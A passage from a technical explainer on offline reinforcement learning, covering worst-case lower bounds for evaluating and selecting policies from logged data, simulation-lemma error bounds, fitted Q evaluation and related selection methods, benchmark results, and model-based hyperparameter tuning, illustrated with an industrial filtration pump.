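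The problem appears only in longer episodes if the two policies are similar. If the behaviour policy chooses the target policy's action 90% of the time, the actions match throughout 12% of 20-step episodes, but only one in 38,000 episodes of 100 steps. The ratio is also hard to compute from real operating logs. A conventional controller always chooses the same action in the same state, so the ratio for any other action would require dividing by zero. For a human operator, the probabilities are unknown.

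A better formula can't always make up for missing data. Li and colleagues describe a "combination lock", a row of states in which one action moves a step forward and the other goes back to the start. Only the last state can give a reward, and a behaviour policy that chooses at random takes exponentially long to reach it. If the log never includes the last state, no method can use that log to tell whether the state gives a large reward or none.

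### Why selection can be as hard as evaluation

Selection is never much harder than evaluation. If an engineer can evaluate every candidate to within ε/2, the one with the highest estimate is at most ε worse than the best. With more candidates, it is more likely that some estimate is badly wrong, but the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

Liu and colleagues prove that selection is not much easier than evaluation in the worst case, by showing how to turn any sound selection method into an evaluation method. They add an imaginary choice at the start of each episode, either to take a fixed reward r and stop or to run the target policy as usual. The selection method then chooses between a policy that always takes r and one that always runs the target policy. Its choice shows whether the target policy earns more or less than r, to within the method's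 tolerance. Repeating this with different values of r narrows the range for the target policy's value, as in a binary search.

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 100, the target policy's true return is 62, and the selection method has a tolerance of 2:

| Fixed reward r | Candidate picked | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Target policy | 50 to 100 |
| 75 | Fixed reward | 50 to 75 |
| 62.5 | Fixed reward | 50 to 62.5 |
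| 56.25 | Target policy | 56.25 to 62.5 |
| 59.38 | Target policy | 59.38 to 62.5 |
| 60.94 | Target policy | 60.94 to 62.5 |

The estimate is the midpoint of the last range, 61.7. When r is within 2 of the true return, as in the third and last rows, a sound method may pick either candidate. The error still can't exceed 3 if all six picks are within tolerance. The total risk of failure is at most δ if each of the six picks fails with probability at most δ/6. No question needs new data from the plant, because the engineer knows what the imaginary choice leads to and can write those records herself.

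So if a log is too small to evaluate some policy to within 3, there is a nearly identical problem in which it is too small to select a policy to within 2. Shortening the list of candidates doesn't help, since the argument works with only two. Selection can still be easy in some cases where evaluation is hard, such as when all candidates have the same return and any pick is correct.

From this, Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound. In the worst case, any sound selection method needs at least on the order of

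A^(H−1) / ε² episodes,

where A is the number of actions available in each state, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the tolerated shortfall in return. "On the order of" leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The bound holds for processes with more than 2H states and for ε up to about 0.35, on a scale where an episode earns either 0 or 1.

The proof uses a chain of H states similar to the combination lock. In each state, only the action that the behaviour policy chooses least often leads onwards, and all others lead to a dead end without reward. The least frequent of A actions has a probability of at most 1/A, so an episode follows the whole chain with a probability of at most 1/A^H. The last action then gives a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with a mean of either 1/2 or 1/2 − 2ε. Telling these means apart takes on the order of 1/ε² episodes that complete the chain, so evaluation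 needs at least on the order of A^H/ε² episodes in total. The exponent for selection is one lower because the imaginary choice takes up a step.

With two actions, 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 2¹⁹ ÷ 0.01, or about 52 million episodes. At one decision per second, collecting them would take 33 years of continuous logging.

The chain comes from *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021), which proves a similar bound for learning a near-optimal policy from logs. The exponent is min(S − 1, H), where S is the number of states and H is the horizon, so the problem stays manageable if either is small. The bound holds even if an engineer designs the behaviour policy to collect the data, as long as she fixes it before seeing any. The best she can do is choose actions uniformly at random. Starting with a good behaviour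 policy doesn't help much, because halving its distance from the optimum can still take exponentially many episodes. If the score is the average reward over an endless run, as it might be for a pump that never stops, no finite log is enough in the worst case.

The required sample is far smaller if one can put the system into any state and try any action there. It then grows roughly with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by about eight. Xiao and colleagues note that such sampling is rarely realistic without a simulator.

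### Coverage and the choice of value function

These bounds are so high because the log almost never includes the state that matters. Most positive results therefore assume good coverage, measured by a number C. C is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of the new policy's probability of being in that state and taking that action to the behaviour policy's. If the new policy would spend 10% of its time at high speed under high pressure, and only 0.1% of the log was recorded in those conditions, C is at least 100. If none of the log was, C is infinite.

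Coverage is enough when there are few states and the log has many records of each. But with continuous sensor readings, the same state almost never occurs twice, so a method has to generalise from similar states. It usually does this by fitting a *value function*, which predicts the remaining return from a state and action. The *function class* is the set of value functions the method can represent, such as all weighted sums of ten sensor readings or all settings of a particular neural network.

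The standard guarantee requires coverage of every candidate and a function class that is *Bellman complete*. Any function in the class can serve as a guess of the return from the next step onwards. Adding the current step's reward and averaging over the possible next states produces a new function, and the class is complete if that function is always in the class too. Under these two conditions, fitted Q evaluation, a common method that works backwards from the last step by repeated regression, needs a number of episodes that grows only polynomially with the horizon. Without completeness, errors can multiply from one step to the next. Adding a single function to a complete class can make it incomplete, so switching to a larger neural network may make the estimates worse.

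Another selection method compares the candidates' value functions by their *Bellman error*, the mismatch between a function's prediction and the reward plus its own prediction one step later. Liu and colleagues show that this method needs stronger assumptions. The log has to cover an optimal policy as well as the candidates, and at least one candidate value function has to be nearly right. Otherwise the method can choose badly even with unlimited data. For example, a value function that is exactly 100 times the correct one leads to optimal actions but has a large Bellman error, so the method can choose a noisy function that leads to worse actions.

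Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee is loose. The shortfall can be as large as 2H√(C × error), where the error is the average squared mismatch per step. With 20 steps, C = 4 and an error of 0.01, this bound is 8, out of a maximum return of 20. However, the engineer can choose the method's own settings by ordinary validation on held-out records, which nobody knows how to do reliably for fitted Q evaluation.

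*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) proves that even with good coverage, it is not enough to assume that the function class contains the correct value function. Theorists had long wondered whether this assumption could replace completeness. In the paper's examples there are two actions, the coverage constant C is at most 16, and the function class contains just two functions, which between them are correct for every possible policy. Any method needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) records to learn a near-optimal policy, where S is the number of states. Ten sensors with 100 distinguishable levels each give 10²⁰ states, whose cube root is about 4.6 million. This lower bound grows without limit as the sensors become finer.

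The difficulty comes from what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, which means that the log in these examples includes states that no policy can reach from the start. Records from those states resemble records from reachable ones and mislead any method about which states lead to which. A plant's log can't contain unreachable states, so Foster and colleagues also proved a version for data that actual policies could produce. In that version, the required number of records is either polynomial in the number of states or exponential in C or in the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

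In both versions the data consist of separate records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, show that complete episodes can make evaluation efficient again. They assume that the log covers everything any policy could reach, that weighted sums of known features can express every policy's value function, and that the engineer knows the behaviour policy's probabilities. The table sums up what these works, and earlier results that they cite, imply for evaluation:

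| Coverage | Function class | Form of the log | Episodes or records needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None assumed | Any | Complete episodes | Exponential in the horizon |
| Good | Complete | Separate records | Polynomial |
| Good | Correct for every policy | Separate records | Grows with the number of states |
| Good | Correct for the target policy only | Complete episodes | Exponential in the horizon |
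| Good | Correct for every policy, and linear | Complete episodes, known behaviour policy | Polynomial |

Keeping a plant's readings in their original order takes little effort, and the last row is a reason to do so. However, a polynomial data requirement can still be impractically large. Tkachuk and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of C⁵H⁷d³/ε² episodes, where d is the number of features. With C = 2, H = 20, d = 10 and a tolerance of 1 on a return of up to 20, that is 41 trillion episodes. That many are sufficient but perhaps far more than necessary, so the figure is a poor guide to how much data a pump would need.

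Learning a policy can require less coverage than evaluating an arbitrary one. The log need only cover one good policy if the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it assigns low returns wherever data are scarce. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from logs, gives this result for complete function classes. For processes with finitely many states, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the required sample size that match up to logarithmic factors. These results are consistent with Xiao and colleagues' finding that a good behaviour policy may not help, because a log always covers the policy that produced it but may not cover the better policy that the engineer hopes to find.

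### A controller that keeps learning

These results all apply to fixed policies. If the controller keeps learning after deployment, the engineer must predict the total reward of a policy that changes with every new observation. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed choosing hyperparameters with a calibration model, also derived a bound on the error in such a model's predictions. Their result extends the *simulation lemma*, a classic bound on the difference between a fixed policy's return in a model and in reality.

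They treat the learner as one large policy whose actions depend on the entire history. Let T be the total number of steps, and let every reward lie between 0 and r_max. The model's reward is off by at most ε_r. For every state and action, the absolute differences between the model's next-state probabilities and the true ones sum to at most ε_p.

The proof works backwards from the end. At the last step only the reward matters, so the prediction is off by at most ε_r. One step earlier, there are three sources of error: the immediate reward (at most ε_r), a wrong next state, and the error already counted for the last step. A wrong next state can cost at most ε_p times the reward still to come, here r_max. With k steps still to come, it can cost ε_p × k × r_max. Adding up all the steps gives

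ε_r T + ε_p r_max (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) ≤ ε_r T + ε_p r_max T²/2.

The bound contains a T² term, so it becomes very large for long runs. If ε_p = 0.001, r_max = 1 and T = 10,000, which is less than three hours at one decision per second, the second term is 0.001 × 10,000² ÷ 2 = 50,000. The return must lie between 0 and 10,000, so any prediction in that range is already within 10,000 of the true value, and the bound adds no information. With this ε_p, the bound stops being informative after 2,000 steps, or 33 minutes.

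An ε_p of 0.001 is already optimistic. If a state and action lead to two next states with equal probability, bringing the typical error down to 0.001 takes about a million records of that pair. Two years of one-second readings contain about 63 million records, enough for 63 such pairs. ε_p also has to hold for every state and action, including speeds the operators never used. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the bound for fixed policies that needs only the model's average error on the logged data. This version adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the behaviour policy, so poor coverage still loosens the bound.

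Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the usual bound can exceed the largest possible return. It adds a fresh error at every step, even after the model's predictions have nothing left in common with reality. They track instead how much the two distributions of states still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε_p/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_p/2)^t remains. With perfect reward predictions and r_max = 1, the largest possible error is then

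T − (2/ε_p) × (1 − (1 − ε_p/2)^T).

Their result also covers a learner if we count its history as part of the state. For the same numbers as before, the formula gives about 8,000, which is no longer impossible but is still 80% of the maximum return.

The bound cannot be improved under the same assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches it. In that case, the real system stays in a good state and earns 1 at every step, but the model gives it a chance of ε_p/2 per step, here one in 2,000, of falling permanently into a state that earns nothing. The model therefore predicts a return of about 2,000 instead of 10,000. A pump model that wrongly predicts permanent breakdowns would make this kind of error. If the plant recovers from disturbances and the model reproduces this, for instance because cleaning the membrane resets its pressure, an error now should have little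 effect on predictions for next week. The bound does not assume such recovery, so the actual error could be much smaller.

### Why a poor model may still rank hyperparameters correctly

To choose a learning rate, the engineer only needs the model to rank the candidates roughly correctly. Suppose three learning rates would earn 7,000, 6,500 and 1,000 on the real pump, and the model predicts 4,000, 3,600 and 200. Every prediction is much too low, but the best learning rate still gets the highest one. Errors that affect all candidates alike cancel out when she compares them.

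Even errors that don't cancel are harmless if the candidates differ enough. According to *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), choosing with a model is certain to find the best candidate if that candidate leads the second best by more than twice the largest prediction error. If the largest error is 8,000, the lead would have to exceed 16,000, which is impossible when returns can't exceed 10,000. The theory therefore can't guarantee that any choice in this example is correct, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the choice may well be.

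Zhao and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement. They suspect that performance usually changes smoothly within a group of good settings and is very poor outside it. The model would then only have to distinguish the good group from the rest, and picking the second-best setting would reduce performance only slightly. They say this hypothesis still needs a proof. It fits the JumpStart sweep, in which avoiding bad settings mattered more than choosing among the good ones, but that sweep covered fixed policies trained from logs.

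The model's errors are also unlikely to cancel when the settings being compared explore different amounts. A setting that explores more tries more actions that aren't in the log, so the model's predictions for it are less reliable than for a cautious setting. If the model predicts bad outcomes for unfamiliar actions, it will tend to favour settings that explore little, whether or not they are best on the real pump. Comparing two learning rates with the same amount of exploration is probably safer than comparing two amounts of exploration.

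### What worst-case theorems mean for one pump

A worst-case lower bound means that every method fails on some process unless it has an enormous log, but a particular pump may not be such a process. In the chain of states, a single wrong action forfeits the entire reward, and nothing learned in one state applies to another. A filtration pump earns some reward every second, usually recovers from one second at the wrong speed, and behaves much the same at 61% speed as at 60%. The engineer can therefore learn something about many similar situations from each record. None of these theorems measures how much that helps, so she can't use them to determine whether two years of logs are enough.

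The theorems rule out a selection method that works for every plant and every log. If a supplier claims to have one, the engineer should ask what it assumes about coverage and the function class, and whether her plant meets those assumptions.

She can partly check coverage by looking up, for each logged state, which action a candidate would choose and whether the operators ever did something similar there. This exposes a candidate that immediately selects 95% speed, but it can miss one that uses familiar actions to bring the plant gradually into unfamiliar states. Completeness is harder to check, and Liu and colleagues note that one often can't verify offline whether the list contains a nearly optimal value function.

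Missing coverage is a problem for her own pump as well as in the worst case. If the operators never exceeded 80% speed, more years of the same logs won't show whether the membrane would tear at 95%. She can learn that only from other knowledge, such as the manufacturer's pressure rating for the membrane.

Published successes at learning from logs are consistent with this, because most come from favourable data. Xiao and colleagues examined the benchmarks of the time and found that nearly all the promising results used logs from a slightly randomised version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider an unrealistic way to collect data.

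## Benchmark tests of choosing a policy from logs

Researchers have tested how well policy selection works on ordinary tasks, which worst-case theorems don't show. They train many policies from a log, score each one using only logged data, and then run them all in a simulator to see whether the highest scorer was the best. The pump's owner might likewise train 50 policies with different algorithms and hyperparameters, score them on her records, and install the highest scorer, but she would have no simulator to check her choice.

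All the tests below measured true returns in simulators. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) explain in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the true returns of so many policies are hard to obtain on a physical machine.

Most papers on learning from logs tune in a simulator instead of scoring policies from the logs. Liu and colleagues point out that CQL's developers chose its learning rate this way, so its published returns show what it can achieve when the best policy is picked by trying policies in the simulator.

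### Rank correlation and regret

*Rank correlation* measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order of the true returns. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the scores and the ranks of the returns. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Kendall's version is the share of all policy pairs that the scores put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order.

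*Regret* is the best candidate's true return minus that of the chosen policy. Researchers often divide it by the gap between the best and worst candidates' returns, so it ranges from 0 to 1. *Regret at k* assumes the engineer can run the k highest-scoring policies and keep the best, so it suits someone who can test only a few policies.

A method can do well on rank correlation and badly on regret. Suppose it puts 19 of 20 policies in the right order but overestimates the worst one enough to rank it first. Spearman's correlation is still 0.71, but the regret is 1, the highest possible. Regret at 2 is zero because the best policy is in second place.

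### Fitted Q evaluation

The most common scoring method in these tests is *fitted Q evaluation*, which estimates a policy's return through a series of regressions. (Q is the usual symbol for a value function that takes a state and an action.) For episodes of fixed length, it works as follows:

1. Fit a function that predicts the last step's reward from the state and action.
2. Move back one step. For each record, find the action that the target policy would choose in the next state, and use the function just fitted to predict what that action would earn. Add the record's own reward, and fit a new function that predicts the sum.
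3. Repeat until the first step.
4. Take the first function's prediction for the starting state and the target policy's action there.

Suppose a pump episode has two steps, and the target policy runs the pump fast and then slowly. In the log, running fast earns a reward of 2 and leaves the membrane clogged half the time. Running slowly afterwards earns 1 if the membrane is clean and 0.5 if it is clogged. The estimate is the average of 2 + 1 and 2 + 0.5, or 2.75. Unlike importance sampling, the method doesn't need a logged episode that follows the target policy from start to finish.

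Even if the operators never ran the pump slowly with a clogged membrane, the fitted function gives a number for that case. If the number is 5, the estimate rises to 5, and the log has no data to correct it.

For tasks with no fixed last step, programs usually train a single neural network and repeatedly move its predictions towards the reward plus its own discounted prediction for the next state. Errors in those predictions can then compound and grow without limit. Liu and colleagues guard against this by rejecting any policy whose estimated return exceeds the largest possible return by more than 100.

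Someone also has to choose the network's size, its learning rate and the number of updates. Error on held-out records is a poor guide to these choices, because the regression targets contain the method's own predictions. If the predictions for the next step are all 5 too high, a network can fit its targets perfectly and still be wrong by 5. Paine and colleagues took these settings from another algorithm and varied only the number of updates. The number of updates made little difference, except that the estimates for one algorithm's policies eventually diverged on one task. They left open how to tune the method.

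### Scoring by Bellman error

Another approach compares the value functions that many learning algorithms produce along with their policies, and picks the one with the smallest Bellman error (the mismatch between one prediction and the reward plus the next prediction). The obvious estimate of this error, the average squared mismatch across the records, is biased when the plant behaves randomly.

Suppose a cleaning cycle gives no reward and leaves the membrane in poor or good condition with equal probability. In the next and last step, the reward is 0 with a poor membrane and 2 with a good one. The correct value function predicts 1 before the membrane's condition is known and 0 or 2 afterward. A flattened function also predicts 1 at first, but then 0.5 or 1.5.

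| | Correct function | Flattened function |
|---|---|---|
| Squared mismatch, cleaning step | 1 | 0.25 |
| Squared mismatch, last step | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The wrong function gets the better score because the estimate includes random variation in the error. Paine and colleagues also tested a score based on this mismatch, and it ranked policies poorly.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, *Identifiable Bellman Error Selection* (IBES), adds a second regression. For each candidate function, it computes the mismatch δ in every record and trains a separate network g to predict δ from the state and action. It estimates the Bellman error as the average of 2gδ − g². If g equals the average mismatch for a given state and action, the result there is the square of that average. In the example, the correct function's mismatches in the cleaning step are +1 and −1, which average to zero, so its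 estimated error is zero. The flattened function still has an error of 0.25 in the last step, so IBES selects the correct function.

The values of δ don't depend on g, so this is an ordinary regression, and held-out records can show which network predicts them best. Liu and colleagues tried networks with 32, 64, 128 and 256 units per layer and kept the one with the smallest held-out error. They tested IBES on two small tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link arm, each with and without random repetition of actions. Choosing the size this way generally did at least as well as fixing it in advance. In the random versions, networks with 32 units did badly even with plenty of data. IBES still has hyperparameters, but held-out records from the log can help in choosing them.

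On these tasks, fitted Q evaluation tended to choose badly when it greatly overestimated one candidate. IBES often did better with few episodes but needed a log that included near-optimal behaviour. Liu and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation to shortlist ten policies and IBES to choose among them, which worked better than either alone.

### Choosing between evaluation methods

An evaluation method used to tune the learning algorithm must itself be tuned by some other means. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes LSTD-Tournament for this. LSTD-Tournament takes several value functions for one target policy, such as those that fitted Q evaluation produces with different network sizes, and picks the most consistent one.

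LSTD-Tournament avoids the bias from randomness by averaging the mismatches without squaring them. It first multiplies each mismatch by a candidate function's prediction, because otherwise the flattened function's last-step mismatches of +0.5 and −0.5 would cancel. It repeats this with every candidate's predictions and uses the largest absolute average as the score. The flattened function's last-step mismatches average −0.5 when multiplied by the correct predictions of 0 and 2. The correct function's average is zero whichever predictions are used. The method's guarantee requires one candidate to be correct and the log to cover the target policy well enough.

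The researchers tested LSTD-Tournament and other selection methods on one simulated task, a hopping robot. They built one set of simulators with 15 strengths of gravity and another with 15 levels of noise, treated one simulator as the real robot, and used each method to pick the best candidate based on 3,200 records. LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable. Some other methods occasionally did better but failed badly when a different simulator was treated as the real robot. For example, choosing the simulator with the smallest prediction error worked poorly when noise was high.

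This experiment measured how accurately the chosen candidate predicted the returns of given policies, not whether an engineer would end up with a better policy. The candidates were also ready-made simulators, and usually one of them was correct. The pump's owner has no simulator, and all her candidates might be wrong.

### An optimistic result and two contrary ones

Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated tasks, which included moving objects with a robot arm and steering a humanoid from camera images. They used three algorithms: behaviour cloning, CRR (which imitates logged actions but favours those with high estimated returns) and D4PG (which maximises estimated returns with no constraint to stay close to the logged actions). They then ran each policy for 100 episodes.

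For behaviour cloning and CRR, fitted Q evaluation achieved rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks. Regret at 5 was generally low and often close to zero. Correlations for D4PG on the humanoid tasks were low. The value estimates the algorithms learned during training were less reliable than those from fitted Q evaluation, and on the humanoid tasks they were highest for D4PG's policies, which were actually the worst. The paper concluded that selection from logs was "within reach".

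Qin, Zhang and colleagues, in *NeoRL*, a benchmark from 2022, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They built 52 tasks in simulated robots, industrial control, building energy, share trading and sales promotion. Their logs imitate those of working systems, whose operators avoid experiments. For most tasks, a controller of low, medium or high quality generated the log with little or no random variation. Logs contained between 100 and 10,000 episodes, and a similar controller supplied a further tenth as many for scoring the policies. (A real operator produced the sales-promotion data, but a simulator still measured the returns.)

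The table shows each method's average rank among ten competitors, where 1 is best. The existing controller is the one that generated the log, with its random variation removed. Weighted importance sampling rescales the importance weights to add up to one.

| How the policy was chosen | CQL | Behaviour cloning | Existing controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials in the simulator | 2.19 | 5.04 | 4.88 |
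| Fitted Q evaluation | 4.35 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 4.60 | 3.77 | 3.69 |

CQL was clearly the best algorithm when its hyperparameters were chosen using trials in the simulator. When they were chosen from the logs, it performed worse than both plain imitation and the controller it was meant to improve on. Qin and colleagues concluded that current evaluation methods could hardly select the best policy. When a candidate set included many very poor policies, both evaluation methods sometimes gave them high scores.

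Liu and colleagues' larger experiment used the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest. They trained 90 policies with CQL, varying the number of training steps and the strength of its penalty on unfamiliar actions, and scored them with fitted Q evaluation on five datasets. The scores had weak rank correlations with the true returns. In a related test of selection, neither fitted Q evaluation nor IBES consistently beat picking a policy at random. Among policies from early in training, IBES tended to choose those with the fewest training steps, because their value functions predicted small values, which produce small mismatches.

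### What could explain the disagreement

Differences between the logs explain part of this. Qin and colleagues point out that earlier datasets, including one that Paine and colleagues used, record controllers that are still learning and trying out many actions. Such data also make the learning algorithms look better. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, CQL's policy for a simulated walker beat the average return in the log by 64 points when trained on data from an older benchmark, but by only 14 when trained on NeoRL's data. NeoRL's smallest logs also left only ten episodes for scoring the candidate policies.

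However, narrow logs can't explain the Atari result, because Liu and colleagues sampled a million records from different stages of a controller's learning. Camera images can't fully explain it either, because Paine and colleagues' humanoid tasks also used them.

The candidate policies probably matter too. In Paine and colleagues' tests, policies that stayed close to the log were easier to rank. Their candidates also differed greatly, with learning rates of 0.001 or 0.00001 and networks of 64 or 1,024 units per layer. The Atari candidates all came from one algorithm and differed in only two hyperparameters, so their returns may have been harder to tell apart. Liu, Zhao and colleagues mention that fitted Q evaluation often diverged on CQL's policies in their early experiments, which could have affected both contrary results.

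The tests also set different standards, because Paine and colleagues reported regret after picking five policies, while the other two groups picked one. As the example with 20 policies shows, a single overestimated policy can ruin the choice when the engineer picks only one, but it does little harm when the engineer can try several.

None of the three groups varied all these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The pump's logs look more like NeoRL's than like those of a controller that is still learning, so its owner should expect results closer to NeoRL's and include the existing controller among the candidates. Her chances improve if the new policies stay close to what the operators did and she can try more than one of them.

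### SOReL: predicting returns with an ensemble of models

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring policies with learned models of the system. Its first method, SOReL, uses only the log to train a policy, tune its hyperparameters and predict its return.

Many different plants could have produced the same log. The Bayesian *posterior* describes how plausible each one is, given the log and what one believed beforehand. Computing it exactly is infeasible for neural networks, so SOReL approximates it with an *ensemble* of them. For the larger tasks, it trains ten networks from different random starting points and keeps the eight with the smallest held-out errors. Each network predicts the reward and the change in the state, and how much they vary by chance. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where the log has fewer records. SOReL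 trains its policy inside these models and gives it a memory so that it can adapt to whichever plausible plant is real.

The models have hyperparameters too. SOReL chooses them with the *posterior information loss*, which measures how far the plausible models are from the true system, averaged over the states that a policy would visit. If the predictions follow bell curves with variance σ², the loss is the sum of two terms:

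loss = E + V.

E is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction, and V is the average squared distance between that prediction and each network's prediction, both divided by 2σ². Suppose three networks predict a membrane pressure of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 bar, the correct prediction is 1.3, and σ is 0.1. Then E = 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5, V = 0.0267 ÷ 0.02 = 1.33, and the loss is 1.83.

SOReL searches for settings that make the loss small and the two terms roughly equal. If E is much larger than V, the networks make similar but wrong predictions, so their agreement gives false confidence.

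Fellows and colleagues prove that the loss limits how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ 2R √(1 − exp(−loss/(1 − γ))).

R is the largest possible shortfall, γ is the discount factor, and the loss is the largest that any policy would give. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.0001 limits the shortfall to 20% of R. When the loss is above about 0.003, the bound exceeds R and gives no information. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to keep the loss small than as a guarantee.

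The calculation also departs from the theory, because the bound concerns the states that a new policy would visit, while SOReL calculates the loss on held-out records from the log. If the pump never ran above 80% speed, the loss on those records doesn't measure the models' error at 95%. Fellows and colleagues expect the networks to disagree there, which would be a warning. The networks may well disagree, but networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake.

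To choose the hyperparameters for learning the policy, SOReL trains a policy with each setting and runs it many times in randomly chosen models from the ensemble. It keeps the setting with the highest median return, because a few absurd predictions can't distort a median. The spread of the returns shows how uncertain the predicted return is.

The researchers tested SOReL on five simulated tasks and compared its predictions of return with those of fitted Q evaluation on two of them. For a simulated cheetah, SOReL's average error was 120, against 470 for fitted Q evaluation. For a hopper, the errors were 70 and 550. SOReL tended to underestimate the return, which is safer than overestimating it.

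Several choices made the test easier. The cheetah figures leave out log sizes at which E and V were far apart, which is partly fair because an engineer could make the same check without running the policy. The researchers collected the robot logs themselves and made sure they included poor, medium and expert behaviour. They also kept the models' hyperparameters fixed to save computing time, so this experiment didn't test tuning the models by posterior information loss. They programmed the rules for ending an episode into the models by hand. The pump's owner would have to supply similar rules, such as when high pressure shuts the pump down.

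### TOReL: 18 strong correlations out of 28

The second method, TOReL, uses the same kind of ensemble to tune other algorithms. It trains a policy with each hyperparameter setting, predicts each policy's return in the ensemble, and picks the setting with the highest predicted return. The predictions can be far from the true returns as long as the two correlate.

Fellows and colleagues tested this on eight simulated datasets with up to four algorithms each, for a total of 28 tuning tasks. IQL and ReBRAC learn directly from the log, while MOPO and MOReL train their policies inside a learned model. The researchers counted a correlation between predicted and true returns as strong if it was above 0.5 and statistically significant at the usual 5% level. (They used ordinary correlation, not rank correlation.) That was the case in 18 tasks:

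| Algorithm | Tuning tasks | Strong correlations | Correlations in the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 8 | 7 | 0.30 |
| MOReL | 6 | 5 | −0.53 |
| MOPO | 6 | 4 | −0.68 and 0.02 |
| IQL | 8 | 2 | six between 0.00 and 0.32 |

Six of the ten failures involve IQL. Its sweep had only nine settings, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.67 to be significant. Low correlations would also do little harm if all nine settings earned similar returns. Still, the six correlations were between 0 and 0.32, which suggests that the predictions contained little information about IQL's settings. One of IQL's two successes is borderline, with a correlation of 0.65 and a p-value that rounds to 0.05.

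MOPO's correlation of −0.68 could be due to chance, because its sweep had only six settings. MOReL's −0.53 on one of the walker datasets is harder to attribute to chance, because it comes from 24 settings and has a p-value of 0.01. On that dataset, settings with higher predicted returns tended to earn less. MOReL's correlations on the other five datasets were all at least 0.93, so an engineer who had seen only those results would have no reason to expect this one.

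On the ten tasks used to compare TOReL with older evaluation methods, TOReL had strong correlations on six and fitted Q evaluation on four. Much of the difference comes from ReBRAC on the hopper data, where TOReL's correlation was 0.98 and fitted Q evaluation's was 0.27. Fitted Q evaluation did slightly better for ReBRAC on the walker and pen-turning data. Even so, the settings TOReL picked did at least as well as those picked by any older method on all five datasets. A method that tunes by trial needed 5,000 to 36,000 simulator samples to match TOReL's choices for ReBRAC on four datasets, and it never matched them on the fifth.

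The researchers ran each setting only once because repeats were too expensive, so the choice of random seed may have affected the results. The evidence is strongest for ReBRAC, which explicitly penalises actions that differ from the logged ones. This fits Paine and colleagues' finding that policies close to the logged behaviour are easier to rank.

### Splitting a small log many times

All these methods become less reliable when the log is small, partly because the results depend on which episodes are used for training and which for scoring. Suppose a log has 100 episodes, and only two show the high reward that a better policy would earn regularly. If the engineer randomly assigns half the episodes to training and half to scoring, both high-reward episodes land in the same half 49% of the time. Then either the learning algorithm has no good episode to learn from, or the evaluation method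 has none to use in identifying a good policy. With 80 episodes for training and 20 for scoring, the chance rises to 68%.

Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022), deal with this by splitting the log repeatedly:

1. Split the episodes at random into two halves, and do this several times.
2. For each split, train a policy with every combination of algorithm and hyperparameters on one half, and score it on the other with an evaluation method such as fitted Q evaluation.
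3. Average each combination's scores over all the splits and choose the highest.
4. Train a new policy with that combination on the whole log, and deploy it.

Nie and colleagues construct an example in which using a single split has a substantial chance of leading to a bad combination, while averaging over many splits almost always identifies the best one. They tested the procedure on eight datasets, with up to 540 combinations, and it produced better policies than the alternatives they tried. All the tests used simulators, including ones for sepsis treatment, a tutoring program for children and robot arms. One of the simulators drew on data from about 200 real students.

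The extra work takes computing time but no time on the plant. The procedure selects a combination of settings but never scores the final policy, which could still be bad because of an unlucky seed. Training several final policies and trying more than one would be sensible, if the plant allows it.

She would also need to decide what counts as an episode, because a pump's log is one continuous record. If she assigned individual seconds to the two halves at random, almost every record used for scoring would have a near-copy in training, and the scores would look too good. Assigning whole weeks would be safer, but two years of data contain only about 104 weeks.

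## Learned plant models for choosing hyperparameters

Fitted Q evaluation and its relatives score policies that stay fixed after installation. If the pump's controller will keep learning in service, its owner has to choose how it learns, and the score of one finished policy tells her little about that. The calibration model, which Han Wang and colleagues proposed in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, is meant for this case. (TOReL also scores settings in learned models, but it judges the finished policies.)

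### Keeping the setting and discarding the policy

An engineer would use a calibration model as follows:

1. Build a model from the log that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a next state.
2. Start an untrained controller inside the model with one hyperparameter setting. Let it learn for a fixed number of steps, and record its average return over that whole time, including its early mistakes.
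3. Repeat this with several seeds, and then with every other setting.
4. Install an untrained controller with the best setting on the real plant, and discard the policies learned inside the model.

An initial policy can be one of the hyperparameters, in which case the controller starts from that policy in both places.

Discarding the policies learned in the model protects the plant from the model's mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the membrane never clogs at full speed. A policy trained in that model might run the real pump at full speed from the first second. A controller that takes only its learning rate from the model doesn't inherit this behavior and learns about clogging from the real membrane.

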